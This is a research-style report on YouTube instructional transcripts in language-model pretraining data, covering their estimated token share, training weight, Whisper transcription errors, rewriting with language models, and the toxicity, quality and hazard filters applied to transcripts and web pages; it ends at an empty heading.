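The transcript of an instructional video may still be impossible to follow. The agar transcript leaves out the hand on the bottle, and a transcript of a lesson on knots could leave out nearly everything the viewer needs. Zellers and colleagues noticed that people in videos tend to ramble, with many uses of "umm" and "yeah", and that they often name the important objects several times. The rambling dilutes the instructions, but the repetition could help a reader who has only the words.

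None of the studies above measured what share of instructional transcripts can be followed without the video. A simple but tedious test would be to give people only the transcripts, ask them to write out the steps and materials, and have someone who knows the task mark the results. Until such a figure exists, the table uses an assumed range of one quarter to three quarters for the share of instructional transcripts that are usable.

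| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of video | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | Reported scale of OpenAI's transcription |
| Tokens per hour | 5,700 | 11,400 | 11,400 | Derived from Kandpal and colleagues; the low value assumes that half the time is silent |
| Instructional share | 2% | 6% | 12% | Labels in McGrady and colleagues; The Atlantic; hours in *Aggregate data, by uploader-chosen category* |
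| Share with usable steps | 25% | 50% | 75% | Assumption |
| Usable procedural tokens | 29 million | 340 million | 1 billion | Product of the rows above |
| Share of ten trillion tokens | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.01% | Division |

The middle estimate is about one token in 30,000, or about 150,000 complete lessons the length of the agar video, which is enough to teach a very wide range of tasks. Estimates range from about 12,000 to nearly 450,000 lessons, mostly because the instructional share and the usable share are uncertain. Better data on either share would improve the estimate far more than a more exact count of hours.

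The hazardous share is the hardest factor to estimate. The 8.42 percent of web documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed with their keyword list can't be used instead, because those documents were removed for containing certain terms, whether or not they explained how to do anything dangerous. As an illustration using fractions that no data support, the middle estimate would include about 15 lessons on hazardous subjects if they made up one in 10,000 usable lessons, and about 150 if they made up one in 1,000.

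A random sample would hardly help researchers measure the share of lessons that are hazardous. In the middle estimate, 3 percent of videos are usable lessons, so McGrady and colleagues' sample of 246,381 videos would include about 7,400. If one in 10,000 of those were hazardous, the sample would most likely contain one hazardous lesson or none. To measure a share this small, researchers would need a targeted search of a large transcript collection, and the result would depend on how well the search detected hazardous speech.

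### How much weight the transcripts get in training

A source's share of the tokens in a corpus can differ from its share in training, because developers repeat some sources and use only part of others. In the Common Pile, for example, YouTube transcripts make up 0.28 percent of the raw text. Their share rises to 1.0 percent after filtering, mainly because the filters removed most of the computer code and left most of the speech. It falls to 0.47 percent in the training mixture for the Comma models.

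That share is about four times what a million hours would make up in a ten-trillion-token corpus. Kandpal and colleagues had less than half as many hours, but their run was only a tenth of that size. They trained a second model on two trillion tokens by going through the same mixture about twice, which repeated each transcript but left the share unchanged.

Kandpal and colleagues based the number of passes partly on experiments. They trained a small model on each source that could supply 28 billion tokens with fewer than four repeats, and gave more weight to the sources whose models scored well. They assumed that smaller sources were of high quality and aimed for six passes through them. The transcripts would have needed about six repeats to reach 28 billion tokens, so under this rule they should have received six passes, which would have raised their share of the mixture to about 2.7 percent.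 The transcripts received only one pass, as did the old books of Project Gutenberg, a collection of about the same size. According to an appendix, however, the team tested every source individually, in which case the single pass may reflect a poor score.

The transcripts are also missing from the last stage of training, called the cool-down. In this stage the developers gradually reduce the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes with each batch of text, and train only on sources they consider especially good. Kandpal and colleagues used about 38 billion tokens from 15 sources. They also left out PubMed's biomedical papers and British parliamentary debates, so the omission doesn't mean they thought the transcripts were bad.

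Comparing transcripts with written instructions by size misses how often a developer repeats each in training. The filtered text of Foodista, a community recipe site, is only 0.08 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the size of the transcripts. The trillion-token model was trained on it six times in the main stage and twice more in the cool-down, where Foodista's share of the mixture rose from 0.012 to 0.11 percent. The two-trillion-token model was trained on each recipe about 16 times, compared with twice for each transcript.

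Other developers may repeat transcripts far more often. Zellers and colleagues went through their video dataset 40 times, and their model was still improving. Their 5.8 billion tokens of speech were close to the Common Pile's total, but they trained on each video about 40 times as often. Comparing the influence of transcripts on two models therefore requires the number of passes and the stage of training as well as the token count.

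A model can be trained on a procedure more often than the number of passes suggests, because many transcripts may explain the same one. If a thousand presenters each explain how to change a bicycle tyre, a single pass through their transcripts gives the model a thousand versions of the steps. An unusual procedure that only one person filmed would appear once. The total token count does not show how many transcripts explain each procedure.

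### Whether the same steps already exist in writing

A transcript adds little procedural knowledge if the corpus already has a written version of the same lesson. Written instructions almost certainly outnumber spoken ones in a large corpus. Even at the high instructional share of 12 percent, a million hours contains only about 1.4 billion tokens of instructional speech. Written tutorials would match that if they made up one in every 7,300 tokens of a ten-trillion-token corpus, and recipe sites, repair forums and software guides surely make up a much larger share of the web.

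The Comma mixture has a similar imbalance. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where people often explain how to fix something, supplied 134.6 billion tokens over six passes, 29 times as many as all the YouTube transcripts, including those that aren't instructional. If one Stack Exchange token in 29 belonged to a set of instructions, Stack Exchange would provide about as much procedural text as the transcripts would even if every transcript token were procedural.

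But none of this shows that the written and spoken instructions cover the same tasks, and the overlap probably varies a great deal. Textbooks and laboratory manuals explain how to pour agar plates, so the technician's quantities and temperatures are unlikely to be new to a model. Manuals are less likely to include the small corrections people make while they work, such as what to do when the agar starts to set in the bottle. A transcript can add these details even if its main steps are common knowledge.

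Deduplication software compares only wording, so measuring how much transcripts overlap with written text requires comparing the steps themselves. A researcher could sample narrated lessons, list the actions, materials and quantities in each, search the written part of the corpus for the same task, and count how many of the listed items appear there. The researcher could then report the share of spoken steps with no written equivalent, separately for common and rare tasks.

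For hazardous subjects, the overlap between transcripts and written text also depends on the filter. Suppose a corpus contains a dangerous procedure in ten web pages and one transcript. Before filtering, the transcript adds very little. If a hazard filter removes all ten pages but misses the transcript, the transcript is the only copy left. An auditor therefore needs to check what the filter did to the written versions before dismissing transcripts because they make up 0.1 percent of the tokens or because the same information is easy to find in writing.

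## Transcribing and cleaning narration, and the errors that remain

Speech recognizers make far more errors on rare words than on common ones, and the names of substances and instruments in a lesson are often rare. Zhao and Van Hamme (2025), in *Refining Transcripts With TV Subtitles by Prompt-Based Weakly Supervised Training of ASR*, tested Whisper on Flemish television. Its error rate was 13 percent for all words but 72 percent for words absent from their training recordings. Developers often clean transcripts with a language model, which can correct some of these errors and make others harder to notice.

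### From sound to text

Whisper processes 30 seconds of sound at a time. According to Radford and colleagues, it first converts the recording to 16,000 samples a second and computes a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. Each column of the grid covers 25 milliseconds of sound, divided into 80 bands of pitch, and a new column starts every 10 milliseconds. Thirty seconds of the agar lesson therefore become about 3,000 columns of 80 numbers.

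A neural network called the encoder then halves the number of columns and turns each remaining column into a list of numbers that represents the sound at that point in the context of the sounds around it. A second network, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time. At each step it uses the encoder's output and the tokens it has already written to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

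Before writing any text, the decoder predicts a token for which of 99 languages the speaker is using, or a token indicating that nobody is speaking. The next two tokens, which the user can set, specify whether to transcribe the speech or translate it into English, and whether to include timestamps. If timestamps are on, the decoder writes a start time before each phrase and an end time after it, to the nearest 20 milliseconds.

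The twelve-minute agar lesson needs at least 24 of these windows. Cutting the audio every 30 seconds would split some phrases, so Whisper uses its own timestamps to set where the next window starts. If a phrase runs past the end of a window, the decoder writes only the phrase's start time, and the next window begins there. A wrong timestamp can therefore make Whisper skip speech or transcribe it twice.

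Radford and colleagues added several rules to catch such failures. The decoder keeps five candidate transcripts instead of choosing only the most likely token at each step. If the result is very repetitive or has a low average probability, the decoder tries again with more randomness. Whisper treats a window as silent only if it assigns a high probability to the no-speech label and a low probability to the text it would otherwise write. These rules and two others reduced the average word error rate on seven sets of long recordings from 11.0 to 10.0 percent.

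### Why a common word replaces a rare one

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio that already had transcripts. The decoder learned to predict the text of those transcripts, so it learned what people usually write as well as what words sound like. The probability of a whole transcript is a product in which every factor depends on both:

> P(transcript | sound) = P(token 1 | sound) × P(token 2 | sound, token 1) × P(token 3 | sound, tokens 1 and 2) × …

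Suppose a narrator says "agar". The sound alone favours "agar" over "auger" by three to one, but "auger" is ten times as common in similar training text. Combining the two gives odds of ten to three for "auger", so the transcript will contain the wrong word. Whisper doesn't calculate the two parts separately, but its training has much the same effect. This usually helps, because the more common word tends to be right, and it lets Whisper fill in a mumbled "the" or "into".

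The decoder can also output text that has no basis in the audio. Early versions of Whisper added plausible names for speakers, and the names were almost always wrong. Many of the training transcripts included speakers' names, so the decoder had learned to add them. Radford and colleagues fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speaker names.

Whisper can give the decoder the text of the previous window as context. This makes the decoder more likely to repeat a word it has already written, whether that is the correct "agar" or the mishearing "auger". In tests, this context reduced the average error rate from 10.2 to 10.0 percent, but raised it from 4.6 to 6.2 percent on jargon-heavy segments from *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*. Adding a rule that stops the decoder from skipping the first words of a window lowered the rate on those segments to 5.3 percent.

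### Choosing a recognizer

Downloading the platform's captions, as Zellers and colleagues did for MERLOT, takes the fewest resources. Automatic captions typically lack punctuation and get rare words wrong. Zellers and colleagues also found that YouTube's system sometimes translated foreign speech into English, and that some of the translations were nonsense.

Day, Christl and colleagues (2023), in *Video Pre-trained Transformer*, ran Whisper on their videos instead, because they considered it more accurate than YouTube's captions. It also let them discard videos in other languages and timestamp each word. They kept only segments with at least 30 words a minute, a fifth of the usual speaking rate. This rule removes silent stretches, but it could also remove the few words a presenter says while working, such as "now leave it until it sets".

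The price of transcription is no longer much of an obstacle. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* gives a price of $0.10 per hour of audio, or $100 per thousand hours. At that price, transcribing the 470,000 hours in the Common Pile would cost $47,000, and the million hours that OpenAI reportedly transcribed would cost $100,000. Live transcription, which a corpus builder doesn't need, costs more. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, found prices equivalent to $120 to $1,020 per thousand hours for live services. The cheapest of these was the least accurate, with an error rate of 11.9 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for one that costs $390 per thousand hours.

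A developer can also run Whisper on its own machines. *Transcribing Educational Videos Using Whisper* (Rao, 2023) reports timings for five sizes of the program, tested at the University of Helsinki in early 2023. The largest took less than a quarter of a video's running time to transcribe it, and the three smallest took less than a tenth.

Whisper's smaller sizes transcribe a typical video nearly as accurately as the largest. *Mi-Go* (Wojnar, Hryszko and Roman, 2023) tested Whisper on 124 YouTube videos from 13 categories, including "Howto & Style" and "Education". The median error rate was 12.2 percent for the smallest size, 8.0 percent for the middle one and 8.1 percent for the largest. The middle one runs about six times as fast as the largest.

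But a developer with a technical corpus has good reason to use the larger program. In one of the videos that Rao tested, a student mentions "domain specific architecture", a term from computer design. One of the smaller versions transcribed this as "Thomas's certificate architecture", while the largest got it right. The conversation had already been about the same subject, so a person following it would probably have understood the phrase even with poor sound.

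### Accuracy on lectures and on current leaderboards

Rao's 25 videos were mostly lectures from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, along with talks at Google and Turing Award lectures. Rao compared Whisper's output with human-supplied captions. For most of the videos, more than 80 percent of the words matched, whichever model size he used. This probably understates Whisper's accuracy, because Rao didn't standardize spelling and punctuation first. Passages that Whisper transcribed but the human captioner had labelled inaudible also counted as errors. Rao picked the videos himself and warns against drawing strong conclusions from them.

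Some of the remaining errors come from speech that people can't make out either. Radford and colleagues sent 25 recordings of broadcasts, phone calls and meetings to professional transcription services. The services that used only people had an error rate a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's, and one that combined people with software had a rate 1.15 points lower.

Speech recognizers have become much more accurate since then. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports that StepAudio 3 ASR, from the Chinese startup StepFun, took first place on Artificial Analysis's index in September 2026 with an error rate of 1.7 percent. The company's previous version had a rate of 4.7 percent.

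These scores may not hold for narration recorded in a workshop or a school laboratory. Half the index in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* comes from a dataset called AA-AgentTalk, a quarter from speeches in the European Parliament and a quarter from company earnings calls. A presenter talking while pouring hot liquid is likely to speak less clearly than a politician at a microphone.

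Hugging Face runs the other main public ranking. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) says it covered 86 recognizers and 12 datasets by March 2026, with separate tests for long recordings and for five European languages besides English. NVIDIA's *Which speech recognition models deliver the lowest word error rates* (2026) reports an error rate of 6.05 percent on this ranking for Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2, a small downloadable recognizer. Cohere says its Transcribe 2 has the lowest English error rate of any downloadable recognizer. The two rankings use different recordings, so 6.05 percent on one can't be compared with 1.7 percent on the other.

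### Technical terms, names and numbers

The word error rate counts every word equally, so a recognizer can have a low rate and still get one term wrong every time. At 1.7 percent, a recognizer makes about 31 errors in the agar lesson, which could include every mention of "agar".

Zhao and Van Hamme measured rare words separately. They had people transcribe about six hours of Flemish news, talk shows, entertainment and drama word for word, then sorted the words by how often each appeared in a separate training set of 760 hours of television. "Rare" words appeared fewer than ten times there, and "unseen" words did not appear at all.

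| Words in the test | Number | Error rate, Whisper medium | Error rate, Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 76,684 | 18.75% | 13.07% |
| Rare words | 1,762 | 38.42% | 29.74% |
| Unseen words | 1,333 | 77.34% | 71.94% |

The larger program's error rate was more than twice as high on rare words as on all words, and more than five times as high on unseen ones. Rare and unseen words made up 4 percent of the test, so they had little effect on the overall rate.

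These percentages don't transfer directly to an English chemistry lecture. Whisper's training data contained far more English than Dutch, and many rare words on television are names of people and places. Some technical terms, such as "acid", are also common in everyday speech. The gap between common and rare words probably exists in science lectures too, since it follows from how the decoder works, but measuring it there would require a separate test.

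Zhao and Van Hamme reduced the gap by giving Whisper the programmes' subtitles as a hint. The subtitles differed from the speech in 34 percent of words, but they contained many of the names. After training with these hints, the larger model's error rate fell from 30 to 24 percent on rare words, but only from 72 to 70 percent on unseen ones. A video's title and description might help in the same way, because they often name the main material or tool. However, a developer can't assume that pasting them in will work, because an unmodified Whisper cut its transcripts short or wrote nothing when Zhao and Van Hamme gave it subtitles.

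Numbers and units cause similar trouble. If a technician says "fifty millilitres" and the transcript has "fifteen millilitres", anyone who follows it will use less than a third of the right amount.

*Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of how well speech recognition models preserve exact values. The test uses 300 recordings of workplace speech containing 1,482 values, including measurements, dates, dollar amounts and file paths. Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had word error rates near 10 percent, but Whisper preserved 87.31 percent of the values (losing about 190) and Parakeet preserved 78.81 percent (losing about 310). These results combine all types of value, so the loss for quantities and units alone could be higher or lower.

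### Missing words and invented passages

A deletion can be harder to notice than a substitution, because the remaining text may still read well. Dropping "not" from "do not lift the lid" reverses the instruction. Radford and colleagues found that Whisper sometimes leaves out the first or last few words of a segment, where a presenter might well be naming the next step.

Training a recognizer on its own output can increase its errors. When Zhao and Van Hamme trained Whisper large-v3 on its own transcripts, its error rate rose from 13 to 21 percent. More than 80 percent of the errors were deletions, often of a whole utterance or its opening. The problem was worst for recordings whose first transcripts were already missing their openings.

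Whisper also inserts words that nobody said. It can get stuck repeating a phrase, or write a passage unrelated to the recording. Radford and colleagues describe both failures without giving a rate for either. Zhao and Van Hamme call repetition rare and associate it especially with people talking over one another. They used transcript length to find and remove the affected transcripts. Unclear speech also triggers insertions. Rao found that Whisper writes its best guess where a human captioner would write "inaudible".

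Silence is a particular concern for instructional video, because presenters often stop talking while they work. The rule for detecting silence lowered the average error rate in Radford and colleagues' tests from 10.6 to 10.2 percent. A developer that turns this rule off to save time risks invented text in those pauses.

Wojnar and colleagues report the most extreme results for YouTube videos. The largest Whisper model had a median error rate of 8.1 percent, but its average was 27.6 percent, and on one video it reached 399 percent. A rate that high means Whisper wrote several times as many words as the uploader's captions contained.

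Some of these may reflect faulty captions rather than inventions. One of the smaller models had an error rate of 25,300 percent on a single video, which would fit a caption file with only one or two words. Wojnar and colleagues suggest that their method could expose uploaders who misuse captions, for example to attract search engines. An auditor who finds a very high error rate therefore has to listen to the recording before blaming the recognizer.

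### Accents, noise and other languages

The type of recording matters as much as the choice of recognizer. Radford and colleagues tested the same version of Whisper on many kinds of English speech:

| Recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clearly read | 2.7% |
| TED talks | 4.0% |
| Interviews with speakers of African American English | 16.2% |
| Meetings, each speaker wearing a headset | 16.9% |
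| Conversation at dinner parties | 25.5% |
| Meetings, one microphone across the room | 36.4% |

The two rows for meetings come from the same collection, and moving the microphone away from the speakers more than doubled the error rate. A lecture recorded with a clip-on microphone probably resembles the TED talks, while a repair filmed on a phone across a garage is closer to the last row. In another experiment, Radford and colleagues added pub noise to clear recordings. Every recognizer's error rate rose quickly as the noise grew louder, but Whisper's was lower than the others' once the noise was loud.

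The higher rate for the interviews could be due to accent, vocabulary, informal conversation or sound quality, and the table doesn't separate their effects. Better data on accents is becoming available. Bezzam (2026) reports in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* that the ranking, which had already added speech in five accents, now includes both varieties.

Whisper's accuracy in languages other than English depends heavily on how much audio it was trained on in each one. Radford and colleagues had 117,000 hours of transcribed speech in 96 of these languages, most with less than 1,000 hours each. They estimate that the error rate halves for every 16-fold increase in training audio, though Whisper did worse than this trend predicts in Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean. Newer recognizers are generally more accurate. Microsoft AI reports an average error rate of 5.2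 percent over 60 languages for MAI-Transcribe-2, though the rate for a few of them could be much higher.

A recognizer can also misidentify the language. In a test of 82 languages that it had learned, Whisper identified the language correctly 80.3 percent of the time. Radford and colleagues' training data appeared to include 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, but most of it was English speech that their software had labelled as Welsh. A developer that relies on automatic language labels to sort its videos could make the same mistake.

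### Joining, punctuating and cutting

Cleaning starts with joining the caption lines, since a line can end in the middle of a sentence or even a two-word term. *2.5 Years in Class* (2025), from researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba, describes a corpus of 75,000 instructional videos on mathematics, science, engineering and computing. The team transcribed the videos with Whisper large-v3 and merged the transcript fragments into coherent paragraphs.

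If the captions have no punctuation, the developer can run a program that predicts where it belongs, but this requires guessing what the speaker meant. "Wait ten minutes stirring gently pour the agar" could mean stirring during the wait or during the pouring, and the text no longer includes the pause that showed which was meant.

A simple word list is enough to remove fillers such as "um" and "er", but removing words such as "right", "like" and "so" is riskier. For example, in "right, turn it right", only the first "right" is a filler.

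Sponsor messages are harder to remove because they are fluent and can appear anywhere in a video. *2.5 Years in Class* describes discarding whole videos whose transcripts looked like advertising or entertainment. It also describes checking short clips within each video and, when a clip had no useful pictures, removing the pictures but keeping the speech. A sponsor message in the middle of a good lesson could survive both checks. Cutting it out requires a program that can find where it begins and ends, and a cut that runs ten seconds too long could remove the start of the next step of the lesson.

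### Rewriting with a language model

Zellers and colleagues used a language model called Grover to turn YouTube's captions into something closer to written English. They had no large set of faulty captions paired with correct ones, so they made training pairs by corrupting news articles. They removed all punctuation and capital letters, put a filler such as "umm" before 1 percent of the words, and replaced 1 percent of the words with others. A quarter of the replacements sounded the same as the original word, to imitate speech recognition errors, and the rest were random. They then trained Grover to recover the original articles.

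This trained the model to do several jobs at once, but gave it few examples of the errors that matter most for technical content. Only about one word in 400 had been replaced by another with the same pronunciation. The articles were also news, so they probably seldom contained laboratory or workshop vocabulary. Real errors also often involve words that sound similar but not identical, such as "agar" and "auger".

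Zellers and colleagues also used the model to discard bad transcripts. They divided each transcript into blocks of 512 tokens, calculated the perplexity of each block, and dropped the whole video if any block scored above 200. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A value of 200 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. The filter removes nonsense, but unusual vocabulary also raises perplexity, so it could remove a correct lesson full of chemical names.

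Later projects can use general-purpose language models instead of training one for the task. *2.5 Years in Class* describes using Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, to make transcripts more fluent without changing their meaning. The team started with 159,565 videos and removed those that were very short, nearly silent or not in English. They then had two other language models assess whether each transcript was relevant to its subject, whether it contained much knowledge, and whether Whisper had produced repetitive or wrong text. The team discarded a video only if both models rejected it.

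The check for transcription errors came before the rewriting. This order is sensible because rewriting can turn a garbled transcript into fluent text, which hides the signs of transcription errors.

Rewriting lowered the transcripts' perplexity from 16.9 to 13.9, closer to the 11.3 and 12.6 of two web-based collections. A model trained on the corpus with rewritten transcripts averaged 31.1 percent on seven tests, against 26.2 percent with the raw ones. This gain of nearly five points gives developers a strong reason to rewrite, though the benefit may differ for a text-only model, since this one also learned from pictures.

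Neither measure shows whether the rewritten text is faithful to the speech. Replacing an unusual but correct term with a familiar wrong one would usually lower the perplexity. The team inspected 100 samples by hand and found that the text explained the pictures correctly, but they didn't compare the text with the recordings. By chance, none of the samples came from chemistry, where small differences between terms matter a great deal.

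Rewriting is most likely to restore a term when the surrounding words leave only one sensible choice. In "pour the warm auger into the dish and let the bacteria grow", a capable language model can infer "agar". It might also correct "cool the agar to fifteen degrees before pouring" to "fifty", because agar is already solid at fifteen.

Cleaning is likely to miss a wrong word that also makes sense in the sentence. If the technician says "sucrose" and the recognizer writes "glucose", the sentence still mentions a sugar, and nothing in it indicates an error. Zhao and Van Hamme saw something similar when they used subtitles to improve transcripts. They could easily correct the spelling of names, but had more difficulty fixing "kennen" (know) where the speaker had said "kenden" (knew), since both fit the sentence.

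A cleaning model is most likely to invent content when a phrase is obviously wrong but gives little clue to what the speaker said. To make "Thomas's certificate architecture" fluent, for example, it may substitute a real term from the wrong field. The result would look more trustworthy than the original error, so readers and hazard filters would be less likely to catch it.

On-screen text can provide the missing evidence, because slides often spell out the terms that a recognizer gets wrong. *2.5 Years in Class* describes extracting about 500 million tokens of on-screen text, nearly twice the 258 million tokens of speech. However, the pipeline rewrites the speech before adding the slide text, so the correct spelling can end up beside a wrong one. A developer could instead give the rewriting model the slides, title and description along with the transcript. This wouldn't help with the agar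 lesson if the technician used no slides and mentioned the ingredient only aloud.

A direct test would compare the raw and rewritten transcripts with one that a specialist had checked against the recording. The developer could then count the technical terms that the rewriting corrected, the correct terms it changed, and the errors it replaced with different errors. This requires keeping the raw transcript, as Zellers and colleagues did by storing both versions of each segment.

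## Comparing the filters applied to transcripts and to web pages

Kandpal and colleagues put the Common Pile's YouTube transcripts through nearly the same final filters as its web pages, and they ran no hazard filter on either. They list the filters used on every source, which makes this the best-documented case. Commercial developers publish much less. Several filter training data for safety, but an outsider can't tell from a general statement that they do so whether transcripts went through the same filter as web pages.

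### The Common Pile, source by source

Kandpal and colleagues give settings for 29 sources of text and separately describe how they treated computer code. The table compares the transcripts with three other sources.

| Filter | YouTube transcripts | Web pages | Books from before 1929 | PubMed papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English score above 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimum length of 100 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
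| Text quality classifier | No | Yes | No | No |
| Likelihood filter for scanning errors | No | No | Yes | No |
| Toxicity classifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replacement of personal data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hazard filter | No | No | No | No |
| Documents kept | 88% | 13% | 91% | 94% |
| Text kept, by size | 87% | 22% | 63% | 93% |

The columns for transcripts and web pages differ in only one filter, the text quality classifier. To remove only noise, the team set an extremely low threshold, keeping any page that scored above 0.0001. None of the other 28 sources went through this classifier, not even the news sites and the recipe site Foodista, which also consist of web pages.

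Web pages had also been through an earlier round of filtering not shown in the table. While building the web source, the team removed menus and other boilerplate, near-duplicates, and pages that contained placeholder text or curly brackets. They also applied the Gopher rules, a widely used set of checks on surface features such as average word length and repetition. They describe no such round for the transcripts. Web pages therefore received more filtering overall, but the extra steps targeted junk and duplicates.

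The likelihood filter is meant to catch the non-words that software often produces when it reads scanned books. It scores a document by how common its words are in a very large collection of text, ignoring their order, and removes documents with very low scores. It would probably miss most errors in Whisper transcripts, because a speech recognizer's mistakes are usually real words, such as "auger."

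The team didn't filter any source in the Common Pile for dangerous technical knowledge, so it didn't single out speech for weaker checks. It didn't even run the toxicity classifiers on the biomedical papers from PubMed, which supplied 36.8 billion tokens to the trillion-token training run, nearly eight times as many as the transcripts.

### Why so many transcripts survived

The team kept 998,104 of 1,129,692 transcripts and 6.85 million of 51.05 million web documents. The two sources were in very different condition when the count began, so the higher retention rate for transcripts does not by itself show that they were filtered more leniently.

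Choosing the YouTube channels by hand excluded most of the junk before anyone transcribed a video. The manual check of the largest websites covered only licences, and a correctly licensed site can still have thousands of nearly empty pages.

Web pages are also more likely to be duplicates. The 52 web snapshots span more than a decade, and the team found many repeats among them. They removed many copies while building the web source, then searched for duplicates again across the whole corpus after filtering. They don't specify whether the final counts reflect this second search, so duplicates could account for part of the drop.

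Other sources in the same corpus also suggest that the share of documents kept depends more on how clean the source was than on how many filters the team applied. The team kept only 12 percent of the documents from Wikiteam, an archive of volunteer-run wikis, even though it did not use the quality classifier on them. It kept 93 percent of the documents from Hansard, the official record of debates in the British parliaments, after only checking their language and replacing personal data. Hansard is also a record of speech, but professional editors prepare it.

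File sizes give some idea of what the filters removed. Rejected web pages averaged about 4.6 kilobytes, compared with 8.5 for those kept, which fits a filter that removes many short and nearly empty pages. Rejected transcripts averaged about 22 kilobytes, more than the 18.6 for those kept, so the minimum length can't have been the main reason for rejecting them. The language filter is a likelier cause. Russian letters usually take two bytes each and Hindi letters three, compared with one for English, so transcripts in those languages would make larger files.

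This is an inference, because the paper gives no count of how many documents each filter removed, including how many transcripts the toxicity classifiers rejected. Anyone could find out by running the published code on the raw transcripts. Running the web filters on the transcripts as well would give a much fairer comparison than the two retention rates.

### Why a calm lesson passes a toxicity filter

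A toxicity classifier is meant to detect abusive or offensive language, and a hazard filter dangerous technical knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues used two toxicity classifiers trained on the Jigsaw dataset, which contains online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. Both use fastText, a simple and fast program that classifies a text by its words. The classifiers learn from the comments to associate insults, threats and obscenities with toxicity.

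A polite lesson contains none of these, so it should pass the filter whatever its subject. The filter might remove a harmless repair lesson because the mechanic swears.

A toxicity classifier can still catch some dangerous material by accident, because it also reacts to certain subjects. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining datasets, describes classifying documents from more than 90 snapshots of the web by quality, subject and toxicity. Documents on sensitive subjects such as war and protest, most of them news articles, had the third-highest share of high-quality text but also high toxicity scores. A report on a bombing might therefore get a high toxicity score, while a neutral explanation of a chemical procedure probably wouldn't.

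Developers also have a reason not to rely heavily on toxicity scores. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, using toxicity labels to decide how often to sample each group of documents lowered a model's average test score from 56.8 to between 53.6 and 55.0. Using quality labels the same way raised it to between 57.2 and 57.9.

A hazard filter needs training examples labelled by subject, and it is hard to separate dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge in a neighbouring field. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied this problem with a harmless substitute, trying to remove medical knowledge from a model while preserving its knowledge of biology. Tone doesn't help distinguish the two subjects, since a medical article and a biology article can be equally polite.

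The researchers' filters worked well on web pages. They measured the effect by how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did. When the filter removed whole documents, the ordinary model needed about a thirtieth of the computing power. When it removed individual tokens, the ordinary model needed less than one seven-thousandth. These results are for their largest models, which are small by commercial standards. All the training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a subject filter works on speech.

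### How quality classifiers treat speech

Kandpal and colleagues filtered the Common Pile's web pages, but not its transcripts, with a quality classifier from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing ways of selecting training data. The classifier, also a fastText program, estimates the probability that a page resembles a set of good examples. *DataComp-LM* kept the highest-scoring pages, whereas the Common Pile removed only the very lowest.

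The good examples are mostly written explanations. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), they come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses, and from popular answers on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The bad examples are random web pages.

A transcript could score well or badly on this scale. A teacher explaining why agar sets might use many of the same words as someone answering that question on Reddit. But the teacher might say "um", abandon a sentence halfway, or say "like so" while pointing at a bottle, which are all uncommon in written answers. Automatic captions without punctuation would differ even more from the good examples.

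In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how quality filters change the mix of text in a web corpus of 200 billion tokens. They sorted the corpus into 24 formats, including "Audio Transcript", which covers interviews, podcasts, lectures and court hearings. They then applied two quality filters, the DataComp-LM classifier and FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which rates a page's educational value.

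The FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers both increased the share of tutorials, knowledge articles, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The team doesn't single out audio transcripts as gaining from both. The DataComp-LM classifier kept many more comment sections than FineWeb-Edu's did, so informal language doesn't necessarily lead to a low score.

These results are only a rough guide to instructional video. Transcripts published on web pages have often been edited, and the agar lesson might count as a tutorial instead of an audio transcript. But Wettig and colleagues released their labelled corpus, so a researcher could pick out the spoken tutorials and check how many each filter keeps.

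A quality filter that favours clear explanations tends to increase the share of procedural content in a corpus, including any dangerous procedures that are well explained. Exempting transcripts from such a filter may let in more rambling speech, but not necessarily more usable hazardous instructions.

Quality classifiers can also be unreliable on the web pages they were designed for. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing the same two classifiers on a small set of difficult web pages that people had labelled good or bad. The set included well-written pages on taboo subjects. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen good page higher than a randomly chosen bad one; guessing would give 0.5.

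| Classifier | AUC, difficult pages | AUC, ordinary sample of web pages |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Reflection AI's own | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The ordinary sample favours the company's own classifier, because the same language model that judged the sample had also labelled the classifier's training data. But the other two classifiers' low scores on the difficult pages suggest that a quality score may not mean the same thing for every kind of text. Reflection AI also found that rules similar to Gopher's would have deleted 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in the technical web pages it chose to keep. Transcripts of spoken demonstrations could lose text in the same way, because some of these rules penalize repetition and presenters often repeat the names of tools and ingredients. The size of that loss can't be known without running the rules on transcripts.

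### Filters made for transcripts

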